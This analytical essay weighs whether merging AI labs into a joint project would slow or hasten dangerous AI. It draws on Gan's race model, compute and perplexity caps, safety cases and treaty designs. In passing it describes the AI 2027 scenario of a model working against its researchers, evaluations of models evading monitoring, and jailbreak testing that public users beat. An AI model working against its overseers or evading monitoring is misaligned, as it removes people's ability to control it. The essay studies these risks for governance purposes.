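Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. The prize for commercial leadership makes up a fraction π of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning that prize. Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, π at one half and κ at 0.075. With that κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

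At a research share of 50%, *V* is 8.3%, so cumulative hazard would fall by 0.083 if all three labs waited a month. A lab that waited alone would remove only its own third of that hazard, a gain of about 2.75%. It would also lose about 2.75%: 0.25% because its payoff would come later and 2.5% because its rivals would be more likely to win the prize. It would therefore gain nothing by slowing down alone. Under a common rule, no lab could get ahead by hurrying, so each would lose only the 0.25% from a month's delay, and all three would gain overall.

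| Who chooses the speed | *V* needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

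Setting *N* = 1 in the condition for racing labs gives *V* = *r*, so a single project with the labs' joint interests would be as patient as labs under a common rule. On these figures, ending the race would make the period almost four times as long, a far larger effect than any plausible gain from pooled compute.

### How far to trust 69 months

The gap between 18 and 69 months depends on several assumptions. The 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. If the probability is 25%, the best common research share is 0.72%, which gives a period of about 48 months by Gan's formula, and the common rule lowers the risk to 4%. If a head start matters half as much, the racing labs themselves slow to 29 months. If full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the common rule extends the period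 to 84 months. Gan also considers a common rule that can delay arrival by at most a year, which gives a 30-month period and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

The result depends even more on safety research making progress. If researchers learned nothing, delay would only mean living longer with dangerous AI systems, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down at all. In the model, safety knowledge accumulates with time at the fixed 5% share. But if researchers can learn how to control very capable systems only by building them, waiting is worth much less.

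Gan's model also can't show that rivalry is why labs are fast. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then chooses κ so that the race produces that share. The result shows how strong rivalry would have to be to make labs go that fast if they faced a 75% chance of catastrophe. Executives who thought the risk was much lower could choose the same speed with much less pressure from rivals. If the true probability at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the shared danger would lead labs to spend more than half their compute on research even without a contest for the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5–10%, but these surveys don't ask about full-speed development through this period, so their estimates aren't directly comparable with the 12% threshold.

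*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some direct evidence that rivals make people take risks. Its 338 participants played a game in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

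The researchers had predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 80–90% higher after the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. Every player had an opponent, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without a rival. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

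Labs might also slow down without merging, if they can watch and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. Both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses while safety research or the other firm catches up. In between, either pattern is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

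If this is right, a merger adds the least restraint when the danger is greatest, because separate firms would already be slowing down. But such restraint is fragile when labs keep their best models secret, because the longer it takes a rival to see a new capability, the larger the lead a firm can build by cheating. Labs do keep new models to themselves for a while, so Gan's picture of each lab setting its speed without regard to its rivals' latest move may be more realistic. After a merger, the former rivals could see one another's results.

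### Adding the pooled chips

In Gan's three-lab and one-lab cases, each lab has its own compute, and the amount per lab stays the same as the number of labs changes. Going from three labs to two therefore removes one lab's compute, whereas a merger would keep it. Gan also studies labs that publish every finding immediately, but averages their research shares instead of adding up their work, so three such labs with a 50% research share progress no faster than one lab at 50%. These choices isolate the effect of incentives but leave out the extra capacity that worries critics of pooling.

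Gan's formula can be extended to include that capacity. If a merged project has *k* times the compute of one lab, √(50/*x*) becomes √(50/(*kx*)). With three times the compute and the research share still at 50%, the period falls from 18 months to about 12.5. If pooling only puts more chips in one place, critics are right that it shortens the period.

| Research share | Months with one lab's compute | Months with three labs' compute |
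|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| 16.7% | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 28.2 | 21.0 |
| 5% | 33.1 | 25.4 |
| 1% | 45.6 | 37.0 |

The project is no faster than the separate labs once its research share falls to 16.7%, a third of 50%, because it then uses only as much research compute as one lab did before the merger. The exponent for research compute doesn't change this break-even share. It affects only how many months the project gains above that share or loses below it. For a merger of the five American labs, which together have 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, the break-even share would be about 14%.

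The research share below which the merged project is no longer faster would be higher if the labs were already learning from each other. In the earlier example with a year's delay, each of three equal labs would benefit from its own work plus a third of each rival's, or 1.67 times its own effort. The merged project's effort is only 1.8 times that of a single lab, so it would no longer be faster once its research share fell below 28%.

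A research share of 16.7% would be a large change for a lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently spent about half or more of their compute on research and development, including safety work. The merged project would have to move a third of its compute from research to customers or safety, or leave it idle. Customers might not want that much more compute, at least at current prices. Moving the whole third to safety would raise safety's share from 5% to 38%, and it isn't clear that there are enough good safety experiments to use that many chips.

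In Gan's model, though, a single project with the labs' joint interests would choose a research share far below the break-even point. Its best plan would still take 69 months, because tripling its compute doesn't change which pace best balances danger against delay. It would need a research share of only 0.02% to reach that pace. The extra compute would matter only if the project wanted to move faster than one lab could. With a 95% research share, the merged project could finish in about 10 months, while a single lab would need almost 15.

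This seems to contradict Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that extra resources always hasten arrival. The results differ because the models treat safety differently. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms can use resources to improve safety, so a firm with more resources can increase both speed and safety. In Gan's model, safety knowledge comes mostly with time, and having more chips in total doesn't help researchers learn faster.

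Suppose instead that the merged project's safety researchers also benefited from three times the compute. By Gan's formula for safety research, they would learn about 1.4 times as fast. Gan's results for faster learning then suggest a period of 50–58 months and a catastrophe probability between 4% and 5%. Pooling would bring arrival forward compared with the 69-month plan and lower the risk. Both the 50–58 months and the 69 months are still far longer than the 18 months of the race.

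### Reasons to hurry without a rival

A single project in Gan's model has only one reason to hurry, a discount rate of 3% a year. A real project would have others, which we can measure as the share of the project's total value, *V*, that its owners would give up to finish a month sooner. The discount rate alone makes that share 0.25%, and the project would take 69 months. By Gan's figures, a share of 2.75% would shorten the project to about 37 months, with a 33% chance of catastrophe, and 5% would shorten it to 28. The share would have to be 8.3% for the project to go as fast as the three racing labs.

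Money is the most obvious reason. If the project has no rivals, a customer who must wait for a better model can't go elsewhere, so most of the revenue is delayed rather than lost. The cost of waiting then depends mainly on the owners' discount rate. Governments can borrow at a few per cent a year, but investors in risky technology companies often want much more. For investors who wanted 25% a year, a month's delay would cost about 1.9%. In Gan's main case, this would shorten the project's period from 69 months to between 37 and 55, still much slower than a race.

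If going at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the same investors would hurry about as much as Gan's racing labs. At a 50% research share, a month of delay is worth only 1.7%, less than the investors would lose by waiting. The merged project would go at least as fast as a single lab at full speed and might use its extra chips to go faster. Whether ending the race slows AI down therefore depends on who owns the project and how dangerous they think it is. A state-backed project that took a 75% risk seriously would slow down a lot, while impatient private owners who expected a smaller risk might barely slow down.

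The stock market could add to the pressure. Martin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. AI stocks fell in the week after the leaders called for a slowdown. If a merged company had public shareholders, it would still have to explain to them why billions of dollars' worth of chips were not producing better models. Google might find this easier than a lab that depends on AI sales, because it earns a lot from advertising.

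In the simulation of Intel without AMD, Intel kept innovating because it needed to sell existing customers another chip. But AI labs charge mostly for use or by subscription, so their customers keep paying while they use an old model. A merged lab could therefore earn from its current models for longer than Intel could from its current chips.

Many people hope advanced AI will cure diseases, in which case more people would die with every month of delay. About 62 million people die each year out of 8.2 billion, or 0.06% of the population a month. Suppose, very optimistically, that AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. Someone who counted only people alive today should then accept a month's delay if *V* is above 0.06%. This is lower than the 0.25% in Gan's common rule, so even a very large medical benefit gives little reason to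 race if the danger is as great as Gan assumes. People who are ill or old might feel differently. Someone in their early eighties has roughly a 0.5% chance of dying each month, and some government leaders are about that age.

Prestige and momentum are harder to quantify. Scientists want to see the result, and politicians want one before the next election. Momentum can also continue after a rival is gone, as it did in the Manhattan Project. Public opinion could instead slow a state-run project. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay by a philosophy teacher, cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

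Pressure from a rival outside the pool would be the hardest to remove. The same essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Those who expect no treaty think the United States has to stay ahead of China, and merging the American labs would not weaken that belief.

Gan's figures suggest that a national merger would still help. If three American labs race an equally strong Chinese lab, they get through the period in 15 months. Merging the American labs would leave two racers. If they were evenly matched and China did not respond by speeding up, they would take 28 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 81% to 53%. An American project with several times its rival's compute could go more slowly still if a larger lead makes the leader more careful, as it does in the model by Armstrong and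 colleagues.

This assumes that racing is in each country's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that governments may overestimate what they would gain by winning and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. If governments agreed, national projects would have less reason to hurry, but so would separate companies whose governments were pressing them to beat China.

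### Whether anyone would pay as much without a race

Rivalry affects how much money labs can raise as well as how they use their chips. A company that fears losing its market will buy chips sooner than one that has the market to itself. In the economist Glenn Loury's 1979 model of patent races, each firm invests less when it has more rivals, but the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. Evidence from real industries is mixed. Fernández Domingos and Han cite research that found an inverted U, in which competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it.

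Some people expect a merger to raise investment. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, notes that mergers in hard drives and cloud computing often coincided with more research spending or better results. It adds that start-ups may innovate more because they hope a large company will buy them. But those mergers left other large competitors in the market, and start-ups could still hope for offers from several buyers. The mergers are therefore better evidence about two AI labs merging than about a single project that replaces every lab.

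Governments have also spent less once a race was over. NASA's share of American federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, before anyone had reached the Moon, and fell to about 1% by 1975. In 1970, the year after the first landing, NASA cancelled three of the remaining Moon missions. The end of the race was not the only reason spending fell, since NASA had also finished building its rockets and launch sites, and the Vietnam War was expensive. But the United States did not find another reason to go to the Moon that was worth as much money. Competition can also raise spending, as when the Wellcome Trust increased its funding for genome sequencing in response to Celera.

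Lower investment would take time to cancel the effect of pooling. Suppose three labs merge at the start of the 18-month period and keep a 50% research share. By Gan's equation for progress, if their compute then doubles once a year instead of twice, they need 14.7 months instead of 12.5 to make the progress a separate lab would make in 18. If they buy no more chips, they need just over 18 months, so even a complete halt to investment would only just cancel the threefold increase in compute over that period.

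The result is very different if the merger happens years earlier. If the merged project's compute then doubled each year instead of quadrupling, a threefold advantage would disappear after 19 months. After three years, the project would have less than 40% of the compute that a single lab would have had without the merger. Long-term contracts for chips and data centres would delay this slowdown, and a government could prevent it by paying for the chips itself.

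Slower investment would also further delay a cautious project. During the 69 months of Gan's common rule, compute grows almost 3,000-fold while labs use less than a thousandth of it for capability research. Investors would have to keep paying for chips used mostly to serve customers with models that were improving only slowly. If they refused, the project would take much longer than 69 months, and any developer outside it would have more time to catch up.

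## Rules meant to keep pooled resources from becoming speed

A pace rule could keep a pooled project from using all its extra chips and researchers to go faster, so supporters of pooling don't have to rely only on the owners' patience. The main proposals each include limits, but the firmest ones apply to developers outside the project. The proposals mostly leave the project's own pace to the judgement of the people in charge.

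### What each design would limit

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the strictest design. Member states would bring leading researchers together in one secure facility and ban training runs above a threshold everywhere else. The suggested threshold was 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and export controls would keep AI chips away from countries that refused to join.

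MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them until researchers could prove them safe. It would build more capable models slowly, and only after such a proof. If no proof came, it would stop and wait. Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would accept or reject a proof. A strict judge might keep the project at GPT-4's level for decades, since many developers think provable safety is out of reach, while one who accepted good test results might barely slow it down.

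Limits could also come before the joint project. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke assumes that NATO countries and China have already capped the compute that anyone may use for a training run. He then considers what should lead them to raise the cap. One possibility is creating a global project, which the signatories could restrict further while everyone else stayed under the original cap. The signatories would still have to decide when the project could build something more powerful. Finke himself recommends an approach without a merger, in which a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The signatories would then have to accept them.

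Under such a treaty, the alternative to a joint project is separate labs working under a cap rather than racing. Pooling would then speed AI up compared with keeping the cap, even if the joint project moved much more slowly than the labs do today.

In *An international project to develop AGI*, William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, drafts a treaty for a project led by the United States. His model is Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. Nine founding members would pool money and chips: the United States, four close allies that share intelligence with it, and four countries that chipmaking depends on. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work. Member countries would need the project's permission to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to accept oversight to show that the model would not do much to automate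 AI research.

MacAskill wants the project to pay for much larger training runs than that. He expects its monopoly to let it slow down later, when AI systems start improving AI. It would follow a scaling policy, which sets the safeguards a developer must have in place before building more capable models. The policy would need two-thirds of the votes to be approved.

The United States would have 52% of the votes. MacAskill lists the major decisions that would need a two-thirds majority, including which company does the work and when to deploy a model, but starting a larger training run isn't among them. Unless the scaling policy said otherwise, a larger run would need only a simple majority, so the American government could approve it alone. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, though MacAskill suspects the United States would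 refuse this. He has become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment.

The allied partnership that Haydn Belfield proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* has the loosest limits. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would share the cost of a large computing cluster and use it to train one frontier model. If this pilot went well, they would pay for a bigger cluster, and then decide again every one to two years. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting its partners.

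The pilot's main goals are to show that the partnership works and to produce a frontier model, so success would lead to a larger project. Staged funding limits how much money the partners risk at once but does little to slow the growth of capabilities. Belfield would not ban outside development, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, so companies would have to join or use older chips. China would stay outside, because Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. The partnership might be slow anyway. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which became notorious for delays.

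### Projects that avoid general-purpose AI

A joint project could also restrict what it works on. *Taking control* (2023) describes MAGIC as a unified safety project whose researchers would study how to control very powerful AI while a global compute cap kept everyone else from racing ahead.

Safety research can still speed AI up if its results get out. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that achieves the same capability with a smaller model that is easier to understand. Anyone who applied that method to the largest existing models could make them much more capable. Similarly, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries.

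Another rule would limit the project to narrow AI. MAGIC's first products would be systems for specific scientific problems, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Pooling data and chips for medicine would do little to bring AI into the dangerous range sooner. But a system that only designs and tests machine-learning algorithms is also narrow, and it could speed up AI progress more than anything else the project made. The rule would therefore need to exclude AI research explicitly, as MacAskill's draft does for large models that members train themselves.

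### Capping compute

A compute cap is the easiest pace rule to state and check, because large training runs need a lot of visible hardware. Its main weakness is algorithmic progress. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *a* every year, a fixed cap of *C* allows an effective compute of

*C* × *a*ᵗ

after *t* years. Effective compute here means the amount that the old methods would have needed to get the same result. With sixfold gains a year, the cap allows 36 times as much after two years.

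| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute allowed after one year | After two years | Where a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to be after two years to allow no increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 times | 6 times | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3-fold | 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 6-fold | 6 times | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 10-fold | 10 times | 100 times | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

The table probably overstates the erosion, because labs that can't test ideas in larger runs should find better methods more slowly. But the erosion has been fast in practice. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek had trained a more capable model than the original GPT-4 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's compute. MAGIC's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP was getting close to allowing the kind of model it was meant to forbid.

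Regulators could lower the cap as methods improve, as Hausenloy and colleagues and MacAskill allow, but a lower cap is easier to break in secret. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 290,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, which would be very hard to hide. If methods improved sixfold each year, the cap after two years would be 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer could break it with about 8,000 chips in the same time. Regulators would also need to know how fast methods were improving, but labs keep their best methods secret.

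If the cap is too high, it may not restrict anyone. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so under MacAskill's threshold it could have trained them without asking permission.

A cap would still cancel a merged project's 11-month head start in training compute if a single lab could already do the largest permitted run, because the project couldn't do a bigger one. The project could still run more experiments and combine its members' methods.

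To limit those as well, a rule would have to cover all the compute a developer uses to improve capabilities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to define what such a rule would count. Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds AI up. Their definition leaves companies free to use the rest of their compute for safety and products.

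The limit on research compute would have to be severe to slow AI progress much. If progress grows with the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes, halving that compute slows progress by only 29%. Gan's common rule for racing labs cuts the research share from 50% to 0.06%. Labs could also still test ideas that need little compute.

### Capping capability

OpenAI's chief scientist wants to limit what models can do instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a shared measure, which shows how uncertain a model is about the text that comes next. Suppose a model reads *n* pieces of text and gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ. Then

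loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = *e*^loss

A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Perplexity falls when a developer trains with more chips or finds better training methods, so algorithmic progress doesn't loosen a perplexity limit the way it loosens a compute cap. That is why a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a better measure for pacing than compute alone.

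Under Pachocki's plan, labs would set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman and Brockman backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

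On 4 December 2026, Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but raised three objections to using perplexity as a limit (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026).

His main objection is that perplexity doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

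Kaplan also thinks that labs could cheat with almost no downside by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains as strong. A limit on initial training alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier for alignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that labs could spend the wait finding better ways to train, and so be ready to move quickly as soon as the limit rose.

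Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but OpenAI's own record supports Kaplan's main objection. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but was hardly better at predicting text. A limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have permitted nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

A perplexity limit might still slow AI considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models overall, with a range of 35–75%. If this applied to the leading labs, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to them, particularly since capped labs would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't limit.

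A cap that roughly halved the merged project's speed would more than offset the gain from merging methods. Four merged labs might start out 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as a separate lab, so at 52% of that speed they would progress 0.6 to 0.7 times as fast as an uncapped separate lab. At the top of Ivanov's range, though, a 1.4-fold speedup from merging would cancel the cap's effect entirely.

Kaplan would add measures of how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These cover what perplexity doesn't measure, but a developer can use them only once the model exists. By then, someone could steal it, or it could cause harm during testing.

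### Who judges a safety case

AI companies could instead have to submit safety cases before frontier training runs, as Belfield suggests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to make one. Independent assessors might only comment on the cases at first, but regulators could later refuse permission for a run, as they can for rocket launches.

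A joint project makes it harder to find an independent regulator. If the governments that own the project also appoint its regulator, ministers who want results for their money can put pressure on both. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency in 1974, after years of complaints about this conflict of interest. France's nuclear regulator was able to stop assembly at ITER because it was not part of the project.

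Finke considers letting a council of experts decide whether to lift the limits. Governments could ask it whether doing so would noticeably raise the chance of human extinction over a period such as the next 25 years. But governments might reject its answer if they worried more about unemployment than the experts did, or were willing to take bigger risks.

More specific tests are easier to judge but can make a system look safer than it is. In one case Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to trick a system into producing harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to everyone, several people did within five days.

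### The same rules without a merger

None of these rules requires a joint project. OpenAI proposed perplexity limits for competing labs, and Belfield proposed safety cases for private companies. Sceptics of pooling argue that if governments can agree on a pace rule and verify it, they could apply it to the existing labs. This would slow AI down without combining the resources that might speed it up. If a perplexity cap halved the speed of progress, for example, separate labs would move at 0.5 times their current speed and a merged project at 0.6 to 0.7 times.

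Barnett and Scher (2025) take this approach in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless the world changes course. They want governments to build the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI development, then halt it until researchers can show that continuing is safe, which could take decades. Their plan doesn't require a merger. They also think an American national project would carry a high risk of war, loss of control of AI and lasting authoritarian rule, but a low risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists.

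Supporters of a merger can answer that it would make a pace rule easier to keep. Separate labs have reason to cheat because a lab that secretly crosses a limit can gain on its rivals, whereas members of a joint project would share the gains from breaking the rule. Belfield adds that a training run would be hard to hide in a project with several partners, since the partners would have to know when it was happening and how much compute it used. The project could share some of that information with countries outside it to reassure them.

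A merger would also make some rules easier to set and check. Perplexity scores are hard to compare across labs because labs split text into pieces differently and train on different data. A single project could measure perplexity the same way throughout. Its managers would also know all the members' methods, so they could tell how quickly a compute cap needed to fall. A share of the project's profits might persuade countries to accept limits they would otherwise reject, although governments could share the benefits of separate labs too.

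A merger would reduce inspectors' work less than it seems. Belfield thinks regulators could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. A merger might reduce that to one, but inspectors would still have to check that nobody else was secretly training a powerful model. MAGIC's ban would depend on cloud companies everywhere tracking their customers' training runs.

New hardware could give separate labs some of the same protection. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every party to an agreement had approved it. China and the United States could then each veto the other's largest runs without sharing their models or researchers. But engineers would have to develop these features and build them into new chips, and millions of existing chips don't have them.

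How much a merger would help with enforcement therefore depends on the rule. Inspectors can check a cap on very large training runs almost as well at separate companies as at a single merged one. It would be much harder to check whether a company was passing off capabilities research as safety work, so a merger that removed the reason to lie would help more in enforcing a limit on research compute.

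But governments also have to weigh what would happen if the rule ended. Suppose they limited training runs to the largest that today's leading lab could do, then dropped the limit two years later. If computing power had kept growing fourfold a year, the leading lab on its own could immediately do a run 16 times as large. A merger of the five American labs, with 3.5 times the leading lab's compute, could do one 56 times as large. The merged lab would also have all five labs' methods and no competitor of similar size.

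Governments have abandoned such limits. Finke notes that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although the treaty had no end date. He suggests four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far. At recent growth rates, a separate lab would need about 11 months to match the merged project's compute. In MacAskill's draft, the founding members would hold 67% of the votes, just enough to loosen the scaling policy without any other country's support.

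Belfield would put the project's data centres in the United States, under American security, so an American government that broke with its partners could keep the whole project. MacAskill would put half of the compute in other founding countries and divide the encrypted model between them. That split would make it harder for one country to take over, but it wouldn't slow the project down if all the founders wanted to hurry.

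### Another project alongside the labs

European plans for a "CERN for AI" have a different problem, because a pace rule for a new project would not bind its competitors. If the project followed strict limits while American and Chinese labs did not, it would fall behind and fail to produce the frontier models that justify its cost. If it tried to keep up, it would add another competitor to the race, and in Gan's model, adding a fourth equally strong lab shortens the period of automated AI research from 18 months to 15.

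Belfield cites a 2024 report saying that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. Even with that money, a European project would probably be too small to have that much effect.

But a wider alliance may have more influence than its money alone would give it. Belfield imagines one combining chipmaking in the Netherlands and East Asia with British and Canadian researchers and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. If its members kept those resources from the United States, they could slow American development. He doubts they would, since the East Asian countries rely on America for their defence, and he thinks they would much rather join an American project.

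US allies might gain a place in a joint project just by threatening to build a rival. Forethought discusses an "Airbus for AGI", named after the company that European countries set up to compete with Boeing, as a way for allies to press the United States into sharing control. They could threaten to build their own AI with fewer precautions, or to sell it to China. If the United States gave in, the allies would join a joint project instead of competing with it. If it refused and they went ahead, the race would gain a competitor that had threatened to take fewer precautions.

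## Whether an earlier arrival can be offset by slower progress at dangerous levels

Some supporters of pooling accept that a joint project might reach the dangerous range sooner, but reply that the merger could also lengthen the project's lead. The project could then use the extra months to go slowly through the dangerous range, where added time might be more useful than the time lost beforehand. If so, the last step of the objection fails, because an earlier arrival would not have to mean more risk.

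### A faster start and a slower finish

Hadshar and Davidson set out this argument in their note for Forethought, for a merger of the American labs:

1. Combining the labs' compute speeds up American AI development.
2. China continues at its old speed, so the American lead grows.
3. A longer lead gives the project less reason to hurry, because it can slow down without China overtaking it.
4. The project slows down or pauses between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Hadshar and Davidson think AI first threatens human survival at this stage, and that work on safety and governance is especially valuable then.

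MacAskill had the same hope for his international project. In his note for Forethought, he writes that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He later came to doubt the project, partly because he now thinks AI may speed up its own development less than he once expected. If so, any developer would have more time at dangerous capability levels, with or without a merger.

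Hadshar and Davidson doubt several of their own steps. China might respond to an American merger by centralising too, perhaps faster and more efficiently. China has far fewer chips, but the lead would not change if mergers made the biggest developer in each country four times larger and compute grew equally fast in both, because each country would gain the same number of months. In Dean's forecast, China moves its AI compute towards a single national effort by the end of 2027 anyway, so an American merger would match China's centralisation rather than provoke it.

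Theft could remove the lead altogether. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But its models would be more valuable to steal, and China might attack earlier, before the defences were ready. Forethought therefore expects centralising to help more against weaker thieves than against China.

China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A blockade would delay the American project, but it could also start a war. MacAskill suggests that some countries could threaten cyberattacks, or strikes on data centres, if the United States built AGI alone. His proposed treaty would give countries outside the project a share of the profits if they behaved well, so they would have something to lose by attacking it.

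The last step depends on politics. A government that merged its labs to beat China would have told voters, soldiers and its own staff that losing was intolerable. Hadshar and Davidson think this might make it harder for the government to slow down at the crucial time, even with a longer lead than before.

### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, shows how a merger followed by caution might work. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In the autumn of 2027, researchers find evidence that the company's newest model is working against them. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company presses on and people lose control of AI.

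In the other, the company slows down. A comment by S.K. in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes the passage on what happens next. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain. The companies have to sell OpenBrain most of their compute. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from about 20% to about 50%, an increase equal to nine months of growth at the rate in Dean's forecast. China has about 12%, so OpenBrain goes from having less than twice China's compute to having about four times as much.

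OpenBrain shuts down the suspect model, brings in outside safety researchers and goes back to an older model. It then trains new models whose reasoning people can read. Within months it has a superintelligence that obeys its overseers.

In this ending, the decision to slow down comes before the merger, so the story doesn't show whether a merged project would choose to use its lead for caution. The story also assumes that staff notice the problem while they can still switch the model off, that the government can move the chips quickly, that China stays behind for long enough, and that a few months of work are enough to make AI safe. AI 2027 calls the ending's technical assumptions optimistic and doesn't endorse many of the actions in it. The ending also leaves a small committee in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

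In July 2026 the AI Futures Project itself made a very different recommendation, to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its plan would slow research, make the labs more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

### When a month is worth most

Safety researchers today study models weaker than the ones they worry about. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists and researchers can test the real system. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of slower but still fast progress. After that, the easier problems run out and research returns to roughly its earlier pace. In several of his scenarios, the best plan is to hurry towards AGI and then pause before using it widely. Supporters of a merger hope it would do something similar, but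 Bostrom assumes the windfall and has no measurements of it.

Capable AI could also do much of the safety research. MacAskill expects far more labour to go into safety once AI systems can do research, so he would rather have extra time after that point than before it. He thinks people could control these systems, or pay them, if they were only about as capable as humans. A merger would also bring the best human safety researchers together, though nobody has measured how much this would help.

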